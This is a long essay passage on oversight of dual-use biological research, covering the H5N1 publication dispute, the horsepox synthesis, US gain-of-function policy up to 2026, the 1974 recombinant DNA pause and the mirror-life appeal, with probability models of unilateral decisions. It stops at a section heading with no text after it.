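Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, announced in April that he and the health secretary accepted the new advice. Fouchier's paper also faced a separate review by the Dutch government, which tried to apply export controls to it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

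### The complaint about the March meeting

Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, accused NIH officials of choosing an agenda and speakers that would lead the board to approve publication. He made the accusation in a letter to Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, and the letter soon leaked. The fullest account, *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), comes from the news service of CIDRAP, Osterholm's own research centre at the University of Minnesota. He thought officials wanted a way out of an awkward position more than a careful weighing of risks and benefits, but he did not allege a sinister motive.

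Osterholm's most specific objection was to the choice of experts on who could repeat the experiments. They did the same kind of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka, so the board's decision would affect their own work. He also complained that nobody from frontline H5N1 surveillance had assessed the claimed benefits, and he called the security briefing one of the most useless he had heard. The briefing had not covered the risk that irresponsible researchers would repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories.

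Patterson rejected the charge point by point, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She said NIH had sent members a draft agenda eight days before the meeting and could find no record that Osterholm had commented on it or suggested other experts to invite. Officials from WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had represented surveillance and control, and many members had told her that the security briefing was thorough and helpful. She also argued that the NSABB consisted of experts chosen to give impartial advice and had discussed at length whether the papers would help someone do harm.

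Her reply weakens the suggestion that NIH ignored his objections, but it only partly answers the complaint about expertise. A board of specialists in many fields may have no member who knows how hard a particular technique is for a beginner, and it then has to rely on the people it invites. Two other dissenters shared some of Osterholm's concerns. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge, said that the letter made very valid points, and Relman thought that the process was unbalanced and that there was too little time to assess new data that had not yet been peer reviewed.

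### How independent were the members?

NIH had funded the research, ran the board and funded many of the scientists on it. Michael Imperiale, a virologist and founding member, admitted that the risk of offending a funder by voting against publication had crossed his mind. He said he had followed his conscience in favouring publication of both papers. Fauci called the idea that his institute would take revenge on members "preposterous".

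A shared bias towards publishing cannot easily explain the first vote, because the members had the same funding ties in November, when they all favoured restricting work that NIH had paid for. But their sources of information changed between the two votes. According to Scientific American, most of those at the Geneva meeting were academic flu researchers, and in March the members relied heavily on speakers whom NIH had chosen. Eighteen people who hear the same speakers can make the same mistake, even if their backgrounds differ. Six members voted against Fouchier's paper, so the members' judgements were not fully correlated, but the 12 votes in favour were probably weaker evidence than 12 independent opinions would have been.

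Time may have mattered too. The members had spent more than five weeks on the first recommendation and two days on the second, although by then they knew the subject well.

### Review after the work was done

By the time the board saw the papers, both teams had finished their experiments and Fouchier had described his to a conference audience. Those who could have released the findings included the two teams, the journals and their reviewers. During the review, more than 40 board members and advisers also received the manuscripts, as did the participants in Geneva later. Other laboratories could have made similar discoveries too, since the board expected them to consider similar experiments.

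The dispute also publicised the hazard. Osterholm's leaked letter revealed that Fouchier had told the closed March meeting about a result that was not in his manuscript. The board had recommended that the paper leave out any extra information that would help someone make a virus both highly dangerous and transmissible. *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (CIDRAP, 2012) noted that this advice seemed to refer to the same result, though Osterholm would not confirm it.

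The experiments could have been reviewed earlier. They fell under at least two of the seven headings in the National Academies' 2004 list, and in 2007 the NSABB had urged the government to help researchers report such risks when planning a project. This recommendation had little effect because scientists resisted cumbersome new procedures. Robert Webster, who sat on the 2006 panel that recommended the research, recalled that the panel had considered laboratory safety closely but that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface".

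Whether publishing was a mistake remains unclear. Six years later, Lewis and colleagues described the arguments for and against it as largely unresolved.

### Botulinum type H: what withholding can cost

In the botulinum case of 2013, described earlier, the authors withheld the genetic sequence of a supposedly new "type H" toxin, and later tests contradicted their fears. The authors had asked the journal to let them keep the sequence out of a public database. The journal agreed because no antitoxin was then available, but this was also a reason to let more laboratories check whether a new one was needed.

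The worst case was also less severe than for a contagious virus. Lewis and colleagues think the toxin could have been used as a weapon of terror but would not have caused a global catastrophe, because even states had struggled to spread toxins widely. They suggest that at least limited disclosure may have been better. A commentary on the later tests went further, arguing that impeding competitors' research for personal, professional or commercial reasons is unethical when public health is at stake.

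Sharing the sequence with a few independent laboratories would have exposed the error sooner without putting it online. The details of the flu papers had to reach a much larger group, including health officials in many countries, so restricted sharing was harder to arrange. Withholding those details delayed publication by about five months and, in the majority's view, risked making the United States appear to be keeping health information from the countries most at risk.

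### From reviewing papers to reviewing proposals

The H5N1 dispute moved US review to an earlier stage. On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, the government issued a policy that required federal agencies to check the research they funded for potential misuse. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reports that further rules followed in February 2013, a month after flu researchers ended their voluntary pause. In 2014 a companion policy also required institutions that receive federal money to review such work (Federal Register, 2014).

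Later measures focused on gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread between mammals. In October 2014, the government paused new funding for some of these studies on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. In 2017, it replaced the pause with a framework for reviewing proposals before funding them. In 2024, after the COVID-19 pandemic, it merged its rules into a broader policy that would subject more studies to special review, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

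The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that institutions were preparing for that policy to take effect on 6 May 2025. That month, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for new rules. In September, Reason (2025) reported that officials had missed the order's deadlines. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026.

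| Measure | When review happens | Privately funded work | Work outside the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 policy | During funding decisions and the research itself | Not covered | Only if US-funded |
| October 2014 pause | New funding stops for selected studies | Not covered | Only if US-funded |
| 2017 framework | Before funding | Not covered | Only if US-funded |
| 2024 policy | Before funding and during the research | Not covered | Only if US-funded |
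| May 2025 order | Funding stops until new rules are ready | Calls for a strategy to limit and track it | Ends US funding in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight |
| July 2026 policy | Before funding, then at least once a year | Institutions with federal life-science funds must report it; others are only encouraged to review it | Bans US funding in countries of concern; requires a risk assessment for other risky projects |

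### The rules in late 2026

The 2026 policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, defined as research that has one of seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility and a changed host range, and could seriously harm society. NIH probably could not fund Fouchier's experiments under that definition. For research that might produce such an outcome, a single national board must first review the proposal and advise the funding agency. The board's members must have no conflicts of interest and include specialists in biology, security, ethics and public health.

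This answers some of the criticisms made in 2012. The board sits above the funding agencies, and researchers cannot take a rejected proposal to another agency's panel. But it sees only the proposals that somebody flags. Scientists must judge whether their own research qualifies for review. Keim warned in 2012 that this was a lot to expect of people who benefit from publishing the research. Their institution and the funding agency check that judgement, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists said their research did not qualify. A scientist or institution that violates the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

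Reviewers of a proposal must also predict its results. In March 2012 the board disagreed about how dangerous the finished viruses were, and nobody could have settled that when NIH chose its priorities in 2006. The new policy therefore requires scientists to stop immediately if their work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, and to notify the funder within 24 hours. Rejecting a project early means there is no finished paper to leak, but nobody may ever learn what the project would have found.

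Some scientists expect the new rules to reject too much research. The American Society for Microbiology warns that the broad definitions will impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Earlier dual-use policies applied only to listed organisms, while the new one is based on risk in general. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long supported tighter controls, thinks the new policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

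The full system will not be in place before 2027 unless institutions move early. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. NIH said in its *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that potentially dangerous projects would stay paused until its own requirements were ready. Its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still carried the same notice in September. The government had therefore suspended this research for more than a year without the new board that would judge future proposals.

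According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take new legislation. The ban does not cover purely computational work unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Journals still decide what to do with finished papers, and some have their own dual-use committees. If a laboratory in Rotterdam repeated Fouchier's experiments with Dutch money, the American board would have no say in whether the work went ahead or where the results appeared.

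## The horsepox synthesis: several boards, one approval needed

In the H5N1 dispute, both journals waited for the advice of one national board. In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a full account of how a Canadian team had synthesised horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, after two other journals had rejected the paper. Several bodies had looked at the work by then, but a refusal by one did not bind the others.

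Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, and a global vaccination campaign wiped it out by 1980. Officially, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold the virus. Horsepox does not infect people, but *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (Inglesby, 2018) points out that a published method for making horsepox also makes smallpox easier to recreate, and almost nobody today is immune to it.

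NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety* (2018) gives the fullest account of how the project came about. Seth Lederman, who ran the New York company Tonix Pharmaceuticals, thought the original smallpox vaccine came from horsepox and that horsepox might make a safer modern one. The virus seemed to be extinct in nature and Lederman could not find a stored sample, so Tonix paid David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, to build it from commercially made DNA. Evans and a colleague, Ryan Noyce, had succeeded by the summer of 2016.

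That November, Evans, a member of the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research, announced the result to the committee in an unscheduled presentation. Tonix issued a press release in March 2017, and *Science* drew wide attention to the work in July, six months before the paper appeared.

### What the team asked of each body

| Body | What the team asked of it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tonix | To pay for the work | Agreed |
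| University biosafety officers | Whether the laboratory work met safety rules | Approved it |
| DNA supplier | To make the DNA | Filled the order |
| US and Canadian dual-use reviewers | Nothing, because their rules did not cover the work | No review |
| WHO smallpox committee | Nothing before the virus existed | Heard about it in November 2016 |
| University lawyers | Whether publishing would break any law | Did not stop it |
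| Four Canadian federal agencies | To evaluate the paper | Gave comments and did not stop it |
| Two leading journals | To publish the paper | Declined |
| *PLOS ONE* | To publish the paper | Accepted it after a dual-use review |

Almost none of these questions addressed whether the world would be better off with the result. Biosafety officers check whether an accident could harm laboratory staff or the neighbourhood, but the main danger here came from the information. Evans told WHO that the authorities "may not have fully appreciated the significance" of some steps in the work.

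According to NTI's *Risky Business*, the American rules did not cover the project for three separate reasons: the money was private, the laboratory was in Canada, and horsepox was not on their list of agents. Defense One's *It's Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017) judged that American regulators would probably have approved the work anyway, because horsepox is no threat to people, but that some European countries might have barred it.

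Evans could easily have asked the WHO smallpox committee first. The question "should anyone synthesise horsepox?" would have told its specialists very little, so asking it need not have spread a secret. Evans says that WHO did know. In 2015, when he served on another WHO group, his conflict-of-interest form mentioned a possible contract with a company that wanted to synthesise a pox virus. But disclosing a possible contract is not the same as asking for advice. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on the smallpox committee, called the experiment "a unilateral act".

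Earlier consultation might have made the synthesis unnecessary. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) held a natural sample, which Evans had traced in 2014. He did not pursue a formal request because he feared a forgotten restriction on the sample might prevent Tonix from selling a vaccine. The published paper described the specimen as "unavailable for investigation". Lederman learned of the sample only in 2017, and told NPR that Tonix would not have wanted a synthetic virus if he had known. Accounts differ on whether CDC would have allowed commercial use. A CDC official said the agency often works with companies, while Lentzos (2018), in *How do we control dangerous biological research*, wrote that CDC would not have given the team permission.

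### The journal that said yes

Two sources support the reports of earlier rejections. Defense One wrote in August 2017 that two leading journals had rejected the paper, and Lentzos gave the same number after publication. The reasons are less clear. NPR found that at least one journal had raised biosecurity concerns, but the other may have refused the paper for ordinary scientific reasons. Defense One also wrote that the paper would probably be published eventually.

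Some publishers have a dual-use committee, a panel that screens papers whose results could be used to cause harm. The committee at PLOS, the publisher of *PLOS ONE*, included editors and outside experts. Its chair, Grant McFadden, was a poxvirus researcher who sat on the WHO smallpox committee and knew Evans well. He and about six other members discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks without consulting outside security experts.

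The committee approved the paper unanimously. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* reprints its explanation that the paper relied on known methods and might lead to better vaccines. Inglesby, who directs a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, had written to the journal to oppose publication, as had David Relman, one of the dissenters in the H5N1 vote. One committee member, Ron Atlas, did not see the letters until a few days before publication, but he doubted they would have changed his mind.

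McFadden's expertise was more useful for judging how new the methods were than for judging who might misuse them, as Arturo Casadevall, a journal editor who had served on the NSABB, told NPR. Because McFadden's own laboratory engineered pox viruses, he may also have shared the field's view of what counts as routine, which makes the unanimous vote less reassuring.

Journals in general may lean the same way. According to a publisher's policy on Springer's website, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, the risks of publishing an otherwise acceptable paper can be expected to outweigh the benefits "only very rarely". That is fair for scientific papers as a whole, but the few that reach a dual-use committee are not typical.

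Relman asked in a letter why the journal could not hold back some details while a wider discussion took place. The case for publishing a partial version was stronger than it had been for the flu papers, because no health agency needed the method to track an outbreak. Inglesby added that the team could have studied horsepox as a vaccine without publishing how they made the virus. Lederman replied that Tonix needed a publication to show investors and partners, and that a patent application would reveal everything anyway. If so, refusal by every journal might not have kept the details secret.

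### Was this the unilateralist's curse?

Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, argued that synthesising horsepox may have been a unilateralist error. He imagines 100 scientists who each decide, impartially and in good faith, whether making the virus would do more good than harm. It stays unmade only if all 100 decide against it. Even if each had just a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, and their errors were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would do so.

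In Lewis's example, the 99 other scientists have all weighed the question and declined, whereas most real poxvirus researchers had probably never considered the project or had nobody to pay for it. Their inaction is therefore weaker evidence that they thought it unwise.

The other difference is that Lewis's scientists act only for the common good, while Tonix also hoped to make money. If regulators approved its vaccine, the company could receive a voucher for faster review of another drug and sell the voucher for perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. Evans was a paid consultant to Tonix, though he said he would not profit personally from sales of the vaccine. Advice to defer to one's peers is unlikely to restrain a company with that much at stake, so a commercial project needs an enforceable rule.

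Lentzos concludes more broadly that those who fund, conduct or publish such research should have to prove that it is not dangerous. This requirement would reduce mistaken releases, but hardly any useful work on pathogens could meet it.

### Were the benefits real?

Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, examined the case for the vaccine, which required four claims to be true: that modern smallpox vaccines descend from horsepox, that a horsepox vaccine would be safer, that existing vaccines are not safe enough, and that somebody would buy a new one. Koblentz doubted all four. The newest vaccines already avoided the heart problems that Tonix cited, and the US government, the only customer large enough to justify the cost, had said it did not want to pay for a new type. Even Evans told NPR that on some days he could argue against the vaccine.

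Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, defend the work by citing future benefits as well as the vaccine. They expect synthetic biology to produce engineered viruses that attack cancer, and perhaps vaccines against malaria and HIV. Koblentz accepts that the work may be useful for cancer treatments. But Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, suggests that a virus without a deadly relative might have served that purpose.

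Most of the scientists quoted when the paper was published were unpersuaded. Some called the project a "mistake" or a "stunt", according to Kupferschmidt (2018), in *Critics see only risks, no benefits in horsepox paper*.

### The "already known" defence

Noyce and Evans also argue that the paper revealed little new information. They say that other scientists had built poliovirus from scratch in 2002, that much of the relevant knowledge was already in print, and that talented researchers do not need a blueprint. In Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus*, Evans said that nobody in the field was surprised. According to WHO, its member states had already discussed in May 2016 how synthetic biology made it possible to recreate the smallpox virus.

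This is good evidence that specialists believed the synthesis could be done, but not that they all believed it or that they knew how to do it. Endy said the paper contained things he would not have known how to do. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, published in 2026, reports that synthesis of this family of viruses had previously seemed infeasible. Lederman, who paid for the work, told NPR that success had seemed so unlikely that Tonix perhaps spent too little time on the implications.

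The defence also conflicts with one of the reasons for doing the experiment. Evans told the WHO committee he wanted to show that recreating a pox virus was more than a theoretical possibility. In Live Science's *People Could Make Smallpox from Scratch in a Lab, Scientists Warn*, the government virologist Peter Jahrling praised him for it because many people had said it could not be done. If the experiment proved them wrong, it also showed anyone with hostile intentions that the attempt was worthwhile. Inglesby objects that the same reasoning would justify creating almost any new pandemic risk to prove that it exists.

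The presentation to WHO had already delivered the warning. Publishing the method 14 months later was a separate decision that needed its own justification.

As with the flu papers, the risk depends largely on who might use the method. Noyce and Evans say that the work still requires advanced training, insider knowledge and scarce facilities. Nautilus' *The Case for More Pox Research* cites a biosecurity analysis that found no substantial increase in risk, particularly from inexperienced people. That is reassuring for now, but Lewis and colleagues recommend judging a hazard by how easy misuse will become as techniques get cheaper. Noyce and Evans report that the cost of synthesising genes had fallen about 250-fold in ten years.

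The dispute spread the idea further. Esvelt notes that anyone familiar with synthetic biology could have guessed that synthesizing large pox viruses was feasible, but that most people would not have made the connection until news reports explained it.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose a paper should stay unpublished, and each of three boards has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it. The researcher submits it to one board after another until one approves it. If the boards' errors are independent, the chance that all three refuse is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the chance that one approves it is about 49%. The chance of approval rises to 67% with five boards and 89% with ten.

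The boards have taken the place of the individual scientists, and the most permissive board decides for all of them, even though no board has become less careful. Inglesby makes the same point about journals, which have their own criteria and advisers. A paper can be published if one journal accepts it, even if many others reject it.

Correlated errors weaken this effect, as they do among individual scientists. With a correlation of 0.5, at least one of the three boards approves the paper 39% of the time. A shared bias towards publishing strengthens the effect. If each board wrongly approves half the time, a researcher who can try three boards gets an approval 88% of the time.

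Extra boards help when a project needs approval from all of them. Three boards, each with a 20% error rate, would let a harmful paper through less than 1% of the time. The horsepox project had to satisfy a funder, a university and a journal, but this protection works only if each body considers the harm in question. Biosafety officers who look only for laboratory hazards will approve a safely conducted experiment even if publishing its results would be dangerous.

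The next table compares four ways of using three boards. It assumes that the boards' errors are independent and that each board also wrongly refuses a good paper 20% of the time.

| Rule | Harmful paper published | Good paper blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher tries each board in turn, and boards do not share refusals | 49% | 1% |
| Boards share a record and give earlier refusals full weight | 23% | 7% |
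| One board decides for everyone | 20% | 20% |
| Majority of the three decides for everyone | 10% | 10% |

A shared record works by letting a later board draw inferences from earlier decisions. Suppose that half of the papers are harmful, and that a third board favours a paper which two others have refused. The three judgements together make it 80% likely that the paper is harmful, so the third board should refuse it too. After only one refusal, a favourable judgement brings the odds back to even, and the table assumes that the third board then decides.

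*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* describes how rational scientists can infer earlier refusals. Journal editors could hardly do the same without a record of them, because most papers they receive have never worried anyone, and they usually learn of a refusal only if the researchers mention it.

The record would have to give reasons, since a journal may reject a paper as dull without judging whether it is dangerous. Each board should also write down its own view before reading the record, to keep the boards' errors independent. Somebody would have to keep the record secure, because it would be a list of dangerous papers.

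A single binding decision, whether by one board or by a majority of three, removes the incentive to look for a lenient board. But it requires authority over every journal and, for a project like this one, across borders. Inglesby proposes a more modest national board to advise journals, along with special review before risky experiments begin. Esvelt also favours early, confidential review by experts from several fields.

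### What happened next

WHO ended Evans's membership of the smallpox committee in 2017, after he declared his relationship with Tonix. In October 2018 *PLOS Pathogens*, a sister journal of *PLOS ONE*, published four opinions on the case, including those by Inglesby, by Esvelt, and by Noyce and Evans. In *Horsepox*, Coyne (2018), who edited the opinions, hoped they would help readers judge similar studies. The PLOS committee's deliberations remained private, so other journals could learn little from how it reached its decision.

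The paper also led the US government and companies that make DNA to consider stronger checks on orders. Evans and his critics largely agreed on the need to control dangerous materials. Checks on orders can still work after a mistaken release, because they restrict what people can do with the information regardless of which journal published it.

The gap in oversight of private research lasted much longer. Epstein (2023) still used horsepox to illustrate it five years later in *Private-Sector Research Could Pose a Pandemic Risk*. Even the American policy of July 2026 only encourages institutions without federal life-science funds to review such work.

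In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised another relative of smallpox, vaccinia, the virus used in modern smallpox vaccines. Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, contrasted the silence that followed with the alarm over horsepox, which even the *Washington Post*'s editorial board had shared. Some of the silence was reasonable, since many laboratories already had vaccinia and synthesising it gave nobody access to a scarce virus. But the horsepox paper had also made the second synthesis look less novel. A journal committee asking whether the work used known methods could now answer yes, partly because *PLOS ONE* had published them.

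## The 1974 recombinant DNA pause and the mirror life appeal: agreeing not to proceed

After David Evans's team made horsepox, the main remaining question was who would publish the method. Scientists who fear a line of research can avoid that situation by agreeing not to start it. In 1974, molecular biologists agreed not to perform certain experiments that some laboratories could already do. Fifty years later, another group proposed the same for mirror life, a kind of organism that nobody yet knows how to build.

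### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was learning to make recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. Some of the genes came from a tumour virus, and Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor, feared that they might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut (National Library of Medicine, *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*). Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he put further work on hold. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces both fear and excitement about the technique to experiments by two of Berg's graduate students, some of which they abandoned.

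Berg's restraint applied only to his own laboratory. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Several scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to act, and its president turned to Berg. In April 1974 Berg met seven colleagues at MIT, including James Watson. The meeting led to an open letter, published that July, which asked all researchers to postpone two kinds of experiment until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments involving animal tumour viruses and experiments making bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

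Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that many scientists disliked the request to pause, but that everyone complied. Both helped to organise the Asilomar conference, so they are not neutral witnesses. The pause was voluntary and had no inspectors, so their claim can only mean that no breach came to light.

### Why nobody broke it

It is hard to say how many laboratories could have broken the pause, though the number may well have run to dozens. The technique was new but spreading quickly. More than 140 molecular biologists and geneticists from the United States and twelve other countries came to the conference, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, but not all of them could have done the experiments.

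In the simple model, a norm achieves nothing if everyone with a favourable estimate ignores it. In 1974, some of the scientists who were best placed to go ahead, and had most to gain from it, publicly called for the pause and promised to observe it. The letter's eleven signatories included Cohen and Boyer, whose work had shown that the experiments were possible.

NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, and scientists were used to guidance from its committees. A laboratory that defied the pause would have risked offending the agency it relied on for funding.

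The request was also easy to comply with. It covered specific experiments, so researchers could tell whether it applied to their own plans, and it came with the promise of a conference. A scientist who thought the fears were exaggerated lost a few months by waiting and could then argue at the conference for ending the pause.

### What ended it

The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. In Ornes (2026), *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the historian Luis Campos calls it "incredibly messy and human", though people often remember it as a model of scientists governing themselves. Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and Campos says the participants began drafting guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability.

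The conference decided that most research could resume under strict rules but voted to keep the ban on the most worrying experiments, Time reports. The decision was not unanimous, and some scientists and officials thought lifting the pause was a blunder. If lifting it had required everyone's consent, the pause might have lasted for years, much as a veto in the simple model blocks most good results.

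In mid-1976, NIH issued detailed guidelines that required stronger precautions for riskier experiments. Some work had to use a weakened strain of *E. coli*, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. NIH could relax the rules as scientists learned more, and it did. Those who had thought the technique harmless turned out to be right. By 1995, Berg and Singer write, researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, most of the work was unregulated, and good high schools taught it.

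### The people who had wanted to build mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. It might work just as well as an ordinary bacterium, but immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria would have trouble recognising it.

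In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Mirror bacteria became a favourite. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Ornes that everybody "thought this was cool". The NSF made two awards that year, totalling nearly $4 million, to design and build mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Chemists had warned in 1992 that such organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. But nobody at the meeting specialised in immunology or infectious disease, and Glass says that chemists and biologists knew little of each other's progress.

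The doubts came from people outside the project. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, began funding Kevin Esvelt's research on risks that included mirror life. Esvelt had criticised the horsepox paper the year before. In February 2022 he explained his worries over dinner to David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist who had voted against publishing Fouchier's flu paper, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists he then asked could find one.

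The group gradually grew to include people who had hoped to make mirror cells, such as Kate Adamala, who had shared the NSF money. Through late 2023 and early 2024, the group asked experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. The immunologist Timothy Hand was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He then realised that the cells that first detect an invader rely on handed molecules, so the body might never start making the antibodies.

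This was a good way to poll peers about a hazard. The experts could judge whether a mirror bacterium would be dangerous without learning how to make one, and some of them, like Adamala, had reason to hope it would not be. But their errors were probably still correlated, because they all heard the same argument from the same small group and most had never considered it before. The list of people who later signed the warning also omits anyone who was consulted and remained unconvinced.

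### The warning of December 2024

Before going public, the group briefed the White House, the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments and research funders, and reached the Chinese government indirectly. Zadeh adds in *The Doomsday Organism* that Glass briefed, under embargo, an American committee on the security of engineering biology.

On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published their appeal, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), with a 299-page technical report. Most had begun as sceptics. They argued that mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants and spread through many ecosystems, and that no countermeasure could be deployed widely enough to stop them. They also argued that engineered safeguards would not be enough, because once someone had made a weakened mirror bacterium, others could remove the weakness fairly easily.

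The mirror life appeal recommended that nobody be allowed to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for it. It also aimed to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. It proposed no new limits on most work with individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The restrictions would apply unless "compelling evidence" showed that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

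### Support up to late 2026

By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call to prevent the creation of mirror life. The call came out of a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) lists meetings or talks on mirror life at the Institut Pasteur, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies, among others. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In *Mirror Life* (March 2026), the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for international red lines well before the technology becomes feasible. Scientists planned another large meeting in Singapore for the autumn.

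Funders have also acted to discourage the creation of mirror life, some more firmly than others. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation announced that it would not finance research leading to a mirror microorganism, and Renaissance Philanthropy took a similar position. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert in London, told Ireland in February 2026 that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not yet declared a moratorium even on work aimed directly at mirror life.

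Governments have done less. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) said in July that governments had not yet set out policies on mirror life. In November, RAND, an American research organisation, was still explaining the basics to officials in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), which puts the technology ten to 30 years away.

### How dangerous would it be?

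Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, doubts that mirror bacteria would thrive, because they could not digest much of the world's food and would face fierce competition from ordinary microbes. The warning's supporters reply that some common nutrients have no handedness, and that a slow-growing population can still expand if little kills it.

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, questions whether immune systems would fail to detect mirror organisms. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), he points out that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several existing antibiotics to work against mirror organisms, although early computer simulations that Fady helped produce suggest that few would.

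Researchers can test both points safely on single molecules, and Fady's organisation has offered grants for such work. But researchers cannot observe a whole infection without building the organism. The condition for ending the norm is therefore much harder to meet than the 1974 condition. Berg and his colleagues had promised a conference, which they could hold whatever its conclusions. Mirror life's supporters would have to produce convincing evidence of safety without running the most informative experiment. This stricter condition makes sense if the danger is as great as those who made the appeal fear, but it could keep the norm in place indefinitely even if they are wrong.

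### Where to draw the line

Almost nobody defends building a mirror bacterium, but researchers disagree about the earlier steps, especially building a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has worked towards one for a decade because it might produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry can. Zhu sees a wide gap between such a tool and a living organism. Glass thinks a mirror ribosome would shorten the 10-to-30-year estimate, and Adamala considers the ribosome the natural place to stop.

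Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company working on mirror molecules and helped to write the warning, says the history of regulation supports stopping well short of disaster. If a rule forbids only the last step, a small breach may be irreversible. But a rule that stops work earlier blocks more useful research, and more scientists will dispute it. The 1974 letter largely avoided this trade-off because the pause it requested had to last only a few months.

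### How long a norm has to hold

Suppose each group able to break a norm has a 1% chance of doing so in any year, and the groups decide independently. The table gives the chance that at least one group breaks the norm.

| Capable groups | Seven months | Two years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| 50 | 25% | 63% | Over 99% |

A permanent norm may fail even with very few groups, although a short pause can survive among many. If each of five groups has an independent 1% chance of breaching the norm each year, the chance of at least one breach over twenty years is 63%. If common funders reduced each group's annual chance to 0.1%, the twenty-year figure would fall to 10%.

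On these figures, mirror life looks harder to prevent than recombinant DNA was to pause. But no group can create it yet, and agreement is easier now because few careers or companies depend on mirror cells. Drew Endy, a co-author, told Science Friday that he wanted the discussion to happen before anybody was organised enough to make a serious attempt. The last two years are little evidence that the norm works, however, because nobody could have made a mirror bacterium in that time.

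The voluntary pause that flu researchers announced in January 2012 came much later in the research. It covered some H5N1 transmission experiments and lasted a year, longer than the wait from Berg's letter to Asilomar. Few teams led the field, and NIH had funded both of those at the centre of the dispute. But the pause could only delay further experiments, because Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished the studies that caused the alarm, and both papers appeared during the pause.

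### People who do not accept the norm

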